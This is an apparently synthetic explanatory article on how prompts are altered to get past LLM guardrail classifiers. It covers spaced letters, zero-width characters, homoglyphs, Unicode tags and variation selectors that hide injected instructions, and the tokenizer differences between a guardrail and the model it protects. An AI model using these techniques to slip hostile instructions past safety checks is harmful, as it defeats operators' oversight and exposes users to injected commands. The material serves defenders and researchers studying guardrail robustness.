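# Evading LLM guardrail classifiers with altered characters and adversarial wording

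## Guardrail classifiers and what it means to evade one

A guardrail classifier is a machine-learning model that screens text entering or leaving a large language model (LLM) and labels it as allowed or blocked. The LLM that answers the prompts it lets through is called the underlying model. Companies put guardrails in front of chatbots and agents (LLM programs that browse the web, send mail or run code) because safety training alone does not stop every hostile prompt. An attacker can sometimes get such a prompt past the guardrail by changing its characters or a few of its words, so that the classifier labels it harmless while the underlying model still interprets it correctly. This can work because the two models may interpret the same text differently.

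### The path of a prompt

Suppose a visitor asks a public library's chat assistant, "When does the reading room close on Sunday?" The library's software first passes the question to the guardrail, which returns a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles an attack. The score is low, so the software adds the question to the library's standing instructions and sends both to the underlying model. The model drafts a reply, which goes through a second check, sometimes by the same classifier, before the visitor sees it. If the assistant has to fetch a web page to answer, the page should go through the guardrail too, since anyone may have written it.

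The guardrail is meant to catch two kinds of hostile text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its own safety rules. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend, and it often arrives inside a document or web page. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the model card of a small open guardrail from July 2024, gives an example of an injection. A tool result reporting that a user has logged in scores 0.02, while a similar result that tells the assistant to send the user to an outside site for a password reset scores 0.97. The second text puts an instruction where only data belongs, even though nothing in it is offensive. Meta therefore advised developers to filter users' own messages only for jailbreaks and third-party text for both.

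When a classifier misses an attack on an agent, the attack can lead to actions as well as text. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Meta's open-source guardrail system with a travel-planning agent that opens a poisoned review site. If the classifier flags the page, the software drops it before the agent's model reads it. If the classifier misses it, the agent may pursue the goal planted there, and the remaining defence is a larger model that checks the agent's reasoning for a change of purpose.

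### The kinds of guardrail

Many guardrails are small encoders, models that take in text and output a label. Meta made Prompt Guard by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder from Microsoft, on a mixture of ordinary text and known attacks. Prompt Guard is far smaller than a modern LLM, with 86 million parameters in its main body and another 192 million in its table of word representations. It takes in at most 512 tokens (the units into which software splits text) at a time. The security company ProtectAI also publishes detectors built on the DeBERTa family.

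*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) describes a different design, which NVIDIA's NeMo Guard uses to detect jailbreaks. A general-purpose model first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers in which texts of similar meaning lie close together. This model is not trained on jailbreaks. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, then classifies the embedding as a jailbreak or not. The best forests in the paper had 100 trees.

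An LLM can also serve as the classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to take a policy and a conversation and output the word "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, so the probability of that first token serves as the score. The same model classifies prompts or replies, depending on how the instruction is worded. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), works similarly but adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. It also has a variant that checks a reply token by token while the underlying model is still generating it.

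Some guardrails are available to customers only as a remote service. Prompt Shields, which Microsoft offers on its Azure cloud, takes in user prompts and documents and returns two true-or-false values, one for whether it detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the text. Customers don't get a score or access to the model.

These products detect different things, which complicates comparisons. Llama Guard's categories are kinds of harmful content, such as violence or criminal planning. The second version of Prompt Guard looks only for attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful, according to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten open guardrails on 1,445 prompts, and the Llama Guard models caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of the prompts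 they should have blocked. Most of those prompts came from collections of jailbreaks, which Meta did not mainly build Llama Guard to detect, and this may explain part of the shortfall.

Nearly all guardrails are small compared with the models they protect because the check runs before every call to the model, so its delay and cost fall on every user. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured 92.4 milliseconds for the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 to classify 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor, and 19.3 milliseconds for a 22-million-parameter version. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest of the three Llama 2 models for their guardrail mainly because it was easier to use and cheaper to run.

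A larger guardrail model can catch more attacks, but it is slower, so an operator who wants speed accepts a guardrail that understands less than the model it protects. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both kinds on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in tool outputs. Prompt Guard 2 cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of completed tasks barely changed, from 47.7% to 47.0%. Using a large model to check the agent's reasoning cut the attack success rate to 2.9%, but completed tasks fell to 43.1% and the delay was much longer.

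### From characters to a verdict

Unicode, the standard that computers use for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin letter "a" has the code point U+0061. Software receives the code point, while people read the shape drawn on the screen, which is called a glyph. Two different code points can produce glyphs that no reader could tell apart.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the classifier works only on those numbers, not directly on code points. A common word such as "library" may be a single token, while "l i b r a r y" becomes a sequence of separate letters that probably appeared far less often in the classifier's training data. A person still sees the same word, with odd spacing. The guardrail and the underlying model usually have different tokenizers, so the same character change can affect them differently.

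The classifier computes a score from the tokens. Prompt Guard gives "Write me a poem." about 0.00001 and a blunt request to ignore previous instructions about 0.9999. The operator sets a threshold, and the software blocks any prompt that scores at or above it. Two rates describe the result: recall, the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it blocks.

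Suppose the library tries its guardrail on four attacks and ten harmless messages. The attacks score 0.98, 0.91, 0.72 and 0.40. One harmless message, "Ignore my last message, I meant Saturday", scores 0.81 because it resembles an override. Two others score 0.45 and 0.38, and the other seven score below 0.20.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Recall | Harmless prompts blocked | False positive rate |
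|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

No threshold blocks every attack and allows every visitor's message, because one visitor's message scores higher than two of the attacks. The threshold also determines how far an attacker has to lower a message's score. Rewording that lowers the third attack's score from 0.72 to 0.42 gets it under a threshold of 0.50 but not under one of 0.35. A published evasion figure is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

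How many attacks a guardrail catches can depend heavily on its threshold. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of .987 on Meta's private English benchmark. AUC, the area under the curve, measures a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds, and 1 is perfect. But when Meta set the threshold to block only 1% of harmless prompts, the model caught 21.2% of the attacks, while its successor caught 97.5%. Both figures for the first model can be right only if the share of attacks caught rises steeply just above a 1% false positive rate, so that an operator gets most of the protection by accepting a few more percentage points of false positives. On a different unfamiliar dataset, Meta reported a false positive rate of 3.9%, which would block 390 harmless prompts a day on a service that receives 10,000 of them. Meta suggested a higher threshold or fine-tuning where a rate of 3 to 5% is too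 high.

Qwen3Guard turns the choice into two modes, a strict one that treats controversial text as unsafe and a loose one that treats it as safe. The largest model has an F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a set of English prompts. On ToxicChat, another set of English prompts, loose mode scores higher, with 82.8 against 68.9 for strict mode. The average of 90.0 in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better mode for each benchmark, which an operator who must pick one mode in advance cannot do.

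Error rates also depend on the test data. Galinkin and Sablotny found that the first Prompt Guard blocked 2% of the non-jailbreak prompts in ToxicChat and 51% of those in JailbreakHub, a collection from Reddit, Discord and similar places. Their own random forest missed 4% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub and 81% of those in ToxicChat. The 4% figure may be too low, because they credit both JailbreakHub and the largest part of their training data to the same earlier work by Shen and colleagues, so they may have trained the forest on many of the test prompts.

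### What counts as evasion

An altered prompt evades a guardrail when the guardrail labels it benign but the text still conveys its original meaning to the underlying model. The guardrail should also have flagged the unaltered prompt; otherwise, the alteration made no difference and the case is an ordinary miss.

The second condition matters because scrambling a sentence into noise can get it labeled benign but also destroys the instruction. Many published figures cover only the first condition. The evasion rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of altered malicious prompts that the classifier labels benign. Researchers can measure it without running an underlying model.

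A prompt that fully evades the guardrail may still do no harm, because the underlying model can understand the request and refuse it on the basis of its own safety training. Overcoming that training is a separate task, called jailbreaking the model. An attack succeeds end to end only if the same text gets past the guardrail and also gets the model to do what the prompt asks. Meta cited this double requirement as a reason to deploy Prompt Guard despite its known limits, and added that the classifier tends to detect elaborate jailbreaks more easily than simple ones. If the system also checks the model's output, the attacker has to get past that check too.

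Hostile text can also reach the model without any evasion:

- The operator may have set the guardrail only to record. In the "annotate" mode of Prompt Shields the service can report an attack as detected and not filtered, so the classifier was right and the prompt went through anyway.
- The guardrail may fail or time out, for instance because someone floods it with requests. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that companies place between their applications and AI models, offers a setting that enforces the guardrail's verdicts but ignores its errors. With that choice, a crash opens the door.
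- Part of the text may never reach the classifier. Prompt Guard's window holds 512 tokens, and Meta tells developers to split longer inputs and scan the pieces in parallel. Software that cuts off the excess leaves the rest unchecked.
- A guardrail built from an LLM may stop classifying. Young found two, from NVIDIA and IBM, that in some cases wrote harmful content themselves when they should have returned a label.

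Better settings and engineering fix most of these. Evasion is harder to fix because the verdict is wrong even though every part of the system works as its designers intended.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches for an evasion depends on how much of the guardrail they can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows which small changes to the input would lower the score fastest. Anyone can do this with Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, because their weights are public. With score access, the attacker sees confidence scores but not weights, and can still find out which words matter. If deleting a word lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.88, that word contributed to the score. With black-box access, which is all Prompt Shields provides, the attacker sees only the verdict. If the threshold is 0.5, they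 can't tell when a change lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.55. They can guess, or they can work on a surrogate, which is a model they can inspect and use in place of the target.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Many of the evasion rates for commercial and open guardrails come from a 2025 study by researchers at the security company Mindgard and at Lancaster University. They call a target "white-box" when it returns confidence scores, but this report calls that score access. An attacker therefore needs much less access for their "white-box" attacks than the label suggests, and the findings apply to some services whose weights are private.

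### From spam filters to Prompt Guard

Such attacks are older than LLMs. Galinkin and Sablotny trace them to at least 2008, when attackers optimised the wording of e-mails to get past statistical spam filters. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues described the general problem of evasion at test time, in which an attacker alters the input to an already trained classifier, using the gradient of its score to guide the changes. They demonstrated the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, and also considered an attacker who has no access to the detector and trains a surrogate instead. A year later Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to pictures could make neural networks misclassify them, and most of the modern field grew from that result.

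The best-known early evasion of an LLM guardrail needed no gradients. On 29 July 2024, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence published a way to bypass Prompt Guard, which Meta had released with Llama 3.1 less than a week earlier. According to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, removing the punctuation from a malicious prompt and putting spaces between its letters, a change any reader would see through, made the classifier label it benign in 99.8% of cases. By comparison, Meta's model card listed a recall of 99.9% on unaltered jailbreaks drawn from the same datasets as the training data.

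Meta had warned in the card that Prompt Guard was "not immune to adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, although this one took little knowledge. *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the episode as a hazard because the press reports described a plausible route to harm but no actual victim. The 99.8% is an evasion rate in the narrow sense that it counts the classifier's mistakes, not how often an underlying model would have read the spaced-out letters and obeyed them. Meta changed the tokenizer in the second version to resist this kind of spacing.

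## Invisible, look-alike and re-encoded characters

The spaces that got prompts past the first Prompt Guard were visible, but Unicode also allows changes that readers can't see. It has to cover nearly every writing system, and some of them need characters that have no shape of their own or that look exactly like a letter in another alphabet. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, included all the characters below for ordinary reasons.

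### Characters with no width

Thai, Khmer and Burmese normally have no visible spaces between words. A zero-width space (U+200B) marks where a word ends and a line may break, as the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains. Two related characters control how neighbouring letters connect. Most letters in the Arabic script join to the next one, so Persian writers insert a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) where two letters should stay apart. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) does the opposite. In Indic scripts, the two characters select between forms of a consonant. The joiner also combines several emoji into one, such as individual people into a family.

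These characters are invisible in English text. If someone inserts a zero-width space in the middle of "library", the screen still shows "library", but the stored word has eight code points instead of seven. The title of *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,000 invisible characters. The researchers also searched Google for "The meaning of life" and got about 990 million results. Before they reported the problem, the same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners in it returned none.

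Spammers were already using zero-width characters in 2018, when developers of the SpamAssassin filter found them in extortion e-mails and discussed them. Later that year, the security company Avanan discovered phishing messages that got past Microsoft's checks on Office 365 because their malicious links contained zero-width characters, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021).

### Look-alikes, wide letters and accents

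A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code point. Latin and Cyrillic share many letter shapes, and Unicode encodes the two alphabets separately, so the Latin "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" is U+0430. When Boucher and colleagues replaced one Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter, Google Translate's English-to-Russian output changed from "PayPal" to "папа", which means "father".

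Look-alike characters can come from the same alphabet. In July 2000, a fraudster collected PayPal passwords at a web address that ended in a capital "I" instead of a lowercase "l".

Some pairs of homoglyphs look more alike than others, and the font also affects the resemblance. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that fonts should draw identically and a longer one of characters that people are likely to confuse. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to alter exercises so that people could still read them easily but LLMs could not. Some substitutes for the digit 7 looked quite different from a 7, and popular LLMs recognised many homoglyphs and restored the original character, so the researchers had to check each candidate for both problems.

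Full-width letters come from East Asian computing, where a Latin letter often had to fill the same square as a Chinese character. Older character sets gave these wide letters their own codes, and Unicode kept them so that software could convert old files to Unicode and back without loss. A reader sees "ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ" as "library" with odd spacing, but the two words share no code points.

French, Vietnamese and many other languages use accented letters. Unicode can represent most of them in two ways, as one code point or as a plain letter followed by a combining mark that attaches to it. Another combining mark underlines a letter. Almost all English readers would notice the accents in "lîbrãry" but still be able to read the word.

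### Controls that reorder or erase

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so when a line mixes either with English, software uses the Bidirectional Algorithm to work out the display order. Invisible Unicode control characters can override the algorithm, so a writer can store characters in one order and display them in another. In an example from Boucher and colleagues, the reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored text has an override character followed by 4321. A translation model rendered the sentence in French with the account number 4321. Scammers have used the same controls to disguise file types.

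Other control characters date from the time of teleprinters and text terminals. The backspace (U+0008) erases the character before it, so a stored "lix", a backspace and "brary" can appear as "library", although the software still receives the "x". Unicode inherited these codes from older standards and mostly leaves their meaning to each application, but Boucher and colleagues found that platforms handle deletion in much the same way. They also noted that most systems do not copy erased text to the clipboard, so an attacker generally has to send the raw characters directly to the model and can't rely on a victim to copy and paste them.

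### Tags and variation selectors

The tag block (U+E0000 to U+E007F) was designed to label the language of a passage in plain text. The Unicode Consortium now strongly discourages that use in its chart of the block, but some emoji still use tags. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by tags that spell a code for the country. The block mirrors ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. For example, the letter "H" is U+0048 and its tag is U+E0048. Any English sentence can therefore be written in tags, with one invisible tag for each character.

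A variation selector specifies how to draw the character before it. One changes a check mark from a text symbol into a coloured emoji, and others select variants of Chinese characters or mathematical signs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, count 256 of them, 16 from U+FE00 to U+FE0F and 240 from U+E0100 to U+E01EF. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences*, only the combinations in official lists are valid. A selector after an ordinary letter changes nothing on the screen, but copying and pasting the text preserves it.

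A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte. A run of selectors after an emoji can therefore hold an entire message, though the reader sees only the emoji.

### Perturbed and re-encoded text

These characters can alter a message in two ways. Perturbed text keeps the message's letters, but with some characters added, swapped for others or reordered. In re-encoded text, the whole message is rewritten in invisible code points. One way to tell them apart is to imagine deleting every invisible character, which would remove all of a re-encoded message but leave the letters of a perturbed one.

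| Alteration of "library" | What a reader sees | What is left after the deletion | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width spaces between letters | library | library | Perturbed |
| Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | library | library, with the Cyrillic letter | Perturbed |
| Digits for letters | l1br4ry | l1br4ry | Perturbed |
| Full-width letters | ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ | ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ | Perturbed |
| Letters typed backwards | yrarbil | yrarbil | Perturbed |
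| Letters stored backwards, with an override | library | yrarbil | Perturbed |
| An extra "x" and a backspace | library | lixbrary | Perturbed |
| Tags | nothing | nothing | Re-encoded |
| Variation selectors after an emoji | one emoji | one emoji | Re-encoded |

When text is perturbed, the guardrail classifier receives a damaged version of the hostile words, and the underlying model has to understand the text despite the same damage. Re-encoded text may look nothing like the classifier's training data, and the underlying model has to decode the message before it can follow it.

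Reversed text is a less obvious case of perturbed text. Typing a sentence backwards doesn't add or replace any characters, but a classifier may find none of the words it learned. The text counts as perturbed because its letters are still ordinary and anyone can restore their order. Full-width text is harder to categorise because every code point has changed, but it also counts as perturbed because each letter keeps its position and a recognisable shape. Replacing letters with digits is a simple substitution that any reader can see.

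A thousand-word prompt with a single homoglyph still counts as perturbed text, because the term describes the kind of change, not whether it is large enough to affect the classifier's verdict.

Invisible characters of the same family can either perturb text or re-encode it. Zero-width characters usually perturb, but Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, used two of them as the digits 0 and 1 and wrote each character of a hidden instruction as eight digits. The instruction "Reply VIOLET", which has twelve characters including the space, became 96 invisible ones. Variation selectors can re-encode a message behind an emoji, but Gao and colleagues added selectors that encode no message to the end of a question. This perturbed the text, since every letter of the question was still in place.

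A prompt can also combine visible and hidden text. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) presents a tool for teachers that adds a hidden instruction, written in tags, to a homework assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and the chatbot follows the instruction, the answer contains a telltale phrase. The tool re-encodes the instruction but leaves the assignment unchanged, so the distinction has to apply to each message rather than to the whole prompt.

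*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), the study from Mindgard and Lancaster University, tested twelve character techniques on guardrails. Ten perturb the text and the other two, emoji smuggling and Unicode tag smuggling, re-encode it, so an average over all twelve mixes two different tests. The terminology also differs from that of *Bad Characters*. In Hackett and colleagues, "deletion" means removing letters at random, so that "Hello" becomes "Hlo", whereas in the older paper it means adding letters and erasing them with backspaces. Hackett and colleagues' "bidirectional" text looks reversed to a reader, while the reorderings in *Bad Characters* look normal.

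Members of a Unicode working group have proposed making some of these alterations visible. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, list cases in which an invisible character is "misplaced", such as a tag outside a valid emoji sequence, a selector that follows another selector, or almost any invisible character that repeats the one before it. Programs should display the symbol for a missing character in these cases, to prevent their use in spoofing or prompt injection. The proposal would expose most re-encoded text, which needs long runs of invisible characters. It would be less effective against perturbed text, because the list doesn't cover a single non-joiner between two English letters, and a lone selector after a letter would stay invisible in case a later version of Unicode gives that pair a meaning.

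### Invisible to people or to software

Software can often detect character changes that people can't see. For example, a simple program can find a zero-width space by its code point. Visible changes, such as replacing letters with digits or putting spaces between letters, can still mislead a classifier.

If a tokenizer discards zero-width characters, the model receives the original text and the alteration has no effect. Unicode tag characters can fail for a similar reason. In tests by Aiersilan and colleagues, six of thirteen model configurations never acted on the instruction hidden in the tags, in some cases probably because software had removed the tags before they reached the model.

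Whether people can see an alteration also depends on the display. A font that lacks a rare character usually shows a box or a question mark instead, which reveals the change. This risk seems small on common devices. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested text messages containing invisible characters and homoglyphs over both SMS and its successor, RCS. The characters survived transmission, and the messages looked identical on Android phones and iPhones.

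Invisible changes help an attacker most when other people might read the text. Someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot is usually the only person who sees it, so a visibly odd string of digits and accents works just as well. But a person might read a shared document or web page before an assistant does and notice a strange paragraph containing a prompt injection. They wouldn't notice the injection if it were re-encoded.

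The difference between displayed and stored text also has honest uses. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, mark documents with sequences drawn from 121 invisible characters, which leave the visible text unchanged and let an author later test whether someone trained a model on the documents. The marks survived on four websites, including Wikipedia and GitHub, and passed through six standard pipelines for cleaning training data. An operator who deletes every invisible character would destroy these marks, along with the joiners that Persian and Hindi writers need.

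### *Bad Characters* and its four classes

Much of the later work on guardrails takes its character attacks from *Bad Characters*, which Boucher and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022. They described four classes of alteration (invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions) and tested them on five language tasks, using five open models and three commercial services. An earlier paper, *Fall of Giants*, appeared in April 2021, two months before the first version of *Bad Characters*, with an attack that used only zero-width characters.

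Changes were counted in injections, where one injection was a single invisible character, a single homoglyph, a letter followed by a backspace, or one reordering, which takes ten characters. A program searched for the most damaging places to put them. It started with 32 random candidates and ran each altered sentence through the target model. For at most ten rounds, it built new candidates from the old ones, keeping a new one only if it did at least as much damage. The search required the model's output but not its weights.

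One injection often made a vulnerable model noticeably worse, and Boucher and colleagues report that three could effectively break most models. The test closest to a guardrail ran an IBM toxic-comment classifier on 250 sentences from a Wikipedia dataset. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced its performance by up to 75%. In one example, adding five letters with backspaces to an insult lowered its toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2% without changing how it looked on the screen.

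Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM classifier, on a model that finds names in text, or on one that labels emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers ignored the characters or that the training data had contained them. So even in 2021, invisible characters were not the most reliable class against software, although they are the hardest for people to see.

Another test measured how much an attacker loses without confidence scores. The target was a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker tried to force a chosen answer. With five injections, the best attack succeeded 80.0% of the time when the attacker could see the model's scores and 79.6% when they could see only its answer. Both figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because the attacker tried all three answers for every pair of sentences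 and one of them was already correct, so success starts at about 33% with no injections. The small gap between the two figures still suggests that withholding scores does little to protect a classifier.

On the same model, ten invisible injections worked about as well as five earlier methods that left visible misspellings or substituted words.

These 2021 systems were mostly small models trained for a single task, and none was an LLM guardrail. Several belonged to the BERT family of encoders, as do Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's detectors, so guardrails may have the same weakness, but the 2021 results don't test this. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies the four classes to GPT models that read program code, and garak, an open-source tool for testing LLMs, includes them among its standard probes.

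All four classes produce perturbed text. Re-encoding is useful only against a model that can decode the text and act on it, and the translators and classifiers of 2021 were not built to follow instructions. According to Aiersilan and colleagues, security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading LLMs follow instructions written in tags.

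## How the classifier and the model come to read different texts

An LLM can follow an instruction written in Unicode tag characters only if those characters reach it as tokens. The guardrail usually has a different tokenizer, so the same prompt can reach the two models as different inputs. Even when the inputs are similar, the models may respond differently because they were trained on different text.

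### From code points to a score

Some tokenizers first normalise the text, rewriting equivalent character sequences in one standard form. Unicode defines several such forms, including NFC, which joins a letter and its combining accent into a single code point where one exists, and NFD, which does the reverse. NFKC does the same as NFC but also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of others, so full-width "ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ" becomes "library" and a superscript 2 becomes an ordinary 2. NFKC doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "a".

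*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen existing tokenizers, most of them from well-known language models, and found that ten apply no normalisation, two use NFC, one uses NFD and one uses NFKC. Without normalisation, a vocabulary can contain two tokens for "é" that look the same but stand for different code points.

Most tokenizers then split the text at spaces and punctuation and cut each word into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A learning algorithm builds that vocabulary from sample text, mainly by frequency, so a common word gets its own token and a rare one is split into several. The tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual encoder from Google, has a single token for "doctor" but cuts the misspelling "doctro" into "doc" and "##tro". The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

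Each token's number points to a row in a table of embeddings, one list of numbers per token. The rows don't record spelling. The model learns about "##tro" only from the places where that piece occurred in its training data, and the table doesn't connect it to "doctor".

The classifier's layers combine the embeddings so that each token's numbers reflect the tokens around it, and the last layer produces one raw value per label. Suppose these values are 1 for "harmless" and 3 for "attack". The softmax function raises e to each value and divides by the total, giving an attack score of e³/(e¹ + e³), or 0.88. If an altered character lowers the attack value from 3 to 0.5, the score falls to 0.38, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 lets the prompt through. The character can only lower the score by changing the tokens, because the later steps receive only the tokens.

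### What happens to an unfamiliar character

A tokenizer can drop a character that is not in its vocabulary, replace it with a general "unknown" token, or spell it out in bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all of them can represent any character.

What happens to an unfamiliar character depends partly on the type of tokenizer. WordPiece, which mBERT uses, builds its vocabulary by merging the pieces that most increase the likelihood of the training text. mBERT's version replaces text it can't represent with an unknown token. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. Its byte-level form starts from the 256 possible byte values, so it never needs an unknown token. SentencePiece is a software package that can build a vocabulary in more than one way, and only some of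 its vocabularies include the 256 bytes. Knowing that a guardrail uses SentencePiece therefore isn't enough to predict how it will handle an unfamiliar character.

Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's"). The mBERT tokenizer replaced the whole word with one unknown token because of a single unfamiliar letter, "ğ". Llama 3.2's tokenizer kept "ine" and "in" and spelled the "ğ" between them in bytes, and GPT-4o's had a token for "ğ", so both models could still distinguish the word from any other.

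The table below combines their findings with a test by Li and colleagues, who ran 130 invisible characters through ten tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Type | Zero-width or other invisible characters | Japanese flag emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | WordPiece | Zero-width ones normalised or removed | Unknown token |
| XGLM | SentencePiece | Zero-width ones normalised or removed | Unknown token |
| T5-small | SentencePiece | 6 of 130 ignored, one token for each of the rest | Not tested |
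| RoBERTa | Byte-level BPE | All 130 kept | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE with bytes | Zero-width ones kept | Bytes |
| GPT-4o | BPE with bytes | All 130 kept | Two tokens, for "J" and "P" |

Published descriptions of tokenizers are not always reliable. Altıntaş and colleagues list XGLM as falling back on bytes, yet they report that it produced an unknown token for the flag. They list TokenMonster as ignoring unknown characters, yet it encoded the flag as bytes. An operator who needs to know how a tokenizer handles particular characters should run them through it.

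To measure how much the tokenizer matters, the same researchers trained fourteen language models of about a billion parameters each, identical except for their tokenizers. They asked the models simple questions in normal and altered text. When the English questions used decorative Unicode letters, such as letters in circles, accuracy fell by 53% on average. It fell by only 11% for the model with XGLM's tokenizer, the only one that applies NFKC. Homoglyphs lowered accuracy by 11% on average, ranging from 3% to 28%. Small differences between tokenizers mean little, because there were only 40 basic questions in English.

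A tokenizer that works only with bytes avoids unknown tokens and handles misspellings more predictably, but it produces much longer inputs. In the comparison, ByT5's byte-level tokenizer needed 4.40 tokens per English word, while mBERT's needed 1.15. A 512-token window would hold about 116 words with ByT5 and 445 with mBERT, which is a large difference for a guardrail that has to be fast.

### One sentence through two tokenizers

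*TokSuite* includes the test sentence "Dr Smith is a doctor". Suppose a guardrail uses mBERT's tokenizer and the model it protects uses GPT-4o's. Both tokenizers have a single token for "doctor". This pairing is only an illustration, since Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's detectors build on DeBERTa models.

| Version of the sentence | mBERT's tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | "doctor" is one token | "doctor" is one token |
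| Zero-width space after "a" | Same tokens as the unaltered sentence | At least one extra token |
| Zero-width space inside "doctor" | One token if it deletes the character, fragments if it puts in a space | Fragments |
| Cyrillic "о" in "doctor" | No longer the token "doctor" | No longer the token "doctor" |
| Misspelled "doctro" | "doc", "##tro" | "doct", "ro" |

The zero-width space after "a" is the clearest example of the difference. The mBERT tokenizer either deletes it or turns it into an ordinary space and merges it with the space next to it, which restores the original text either way. Li and colleagues inserted their 130 characters in the same position, between a letter and a space, and GPT-4o's tokenizer added at least one token every time. The classifier would therefore receive the original sentence, while the underlying model would receive a longer one.

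The same character inside "doctor" could disrupt the underlying model more than the classifier. If mBERT's tokenizer deletes the character, the word is restored, but GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps the character and so can't use its token for "doctor". The Cyrillic letter prevents both tokenizers from using their tokens for "doctor", which contain only Latin letters. Altıntaş and colleagues do not list the resulting pieces, which probably differ between the two tokenizers.

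A classifier can miss an altered prompt for three reasons. In fragmentation, the alteration breaks a word that signals an attack into unfamiliar pieces. In information loss, the guardrail's preprocessing deletes the message or makes it indistinguishable from others. In a training gap, the classifier receives the whole message, but in tokens it never learned to associate with attacks. The distinction matters because more training can't fix information loss.

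### Fragmentation

Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025), in *Emoji Attack*, use the term "token segmentation bias" for the change in a model's interpretation of text when a tokenizer splits a word into pieces whose embeddings differ from the original's. They studied judge models, which are LLMs that check another model's replies, rather than classifiers that screen prompts. They took 402 offensive phrases, typically two or three words long, and put a space in the middle of words, as in "bo ok" for "book". The share of phrases that four open judges, including Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2, labelled unsafe fell by 12% on average.

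To find out why, they used a separate, smaller model as a surrogate to measure how far each split moved a word's embedding. Llama Guard was less likely to label a phrase unsafe when the split moved the embedding further. Choosing the split that moved it furthest, instead of the midpoint, reduced detection by another 4%. This supports the explanation, although the embeddings came from the surrogate and not from Llama Guard. The phrases were so short that breaking a single word left Llama Guard with little other text to judge. A long jailbreak contains many more clues, so splitting words could reduce a guardrail's detection by less.

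A test on a detector of AI-written text, rather than a guardrail, shows how the effect grows with the number of altered letters. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, replaced letters in machine-written text with homoglyphs and ran the text through a detector based on RoBERTa, an encoder from Facebook. Here, "evaded" means that the detector scored the text below 0.5 and so classified it as human-written.

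| Letters replaced | Average number of replacements | Texts that evaded the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 13% |
| 10% | 30 | 32% |
| 15% | 45 | 40% |
| 20% | 60 | 41% |
| 30% | 89 | 41% |

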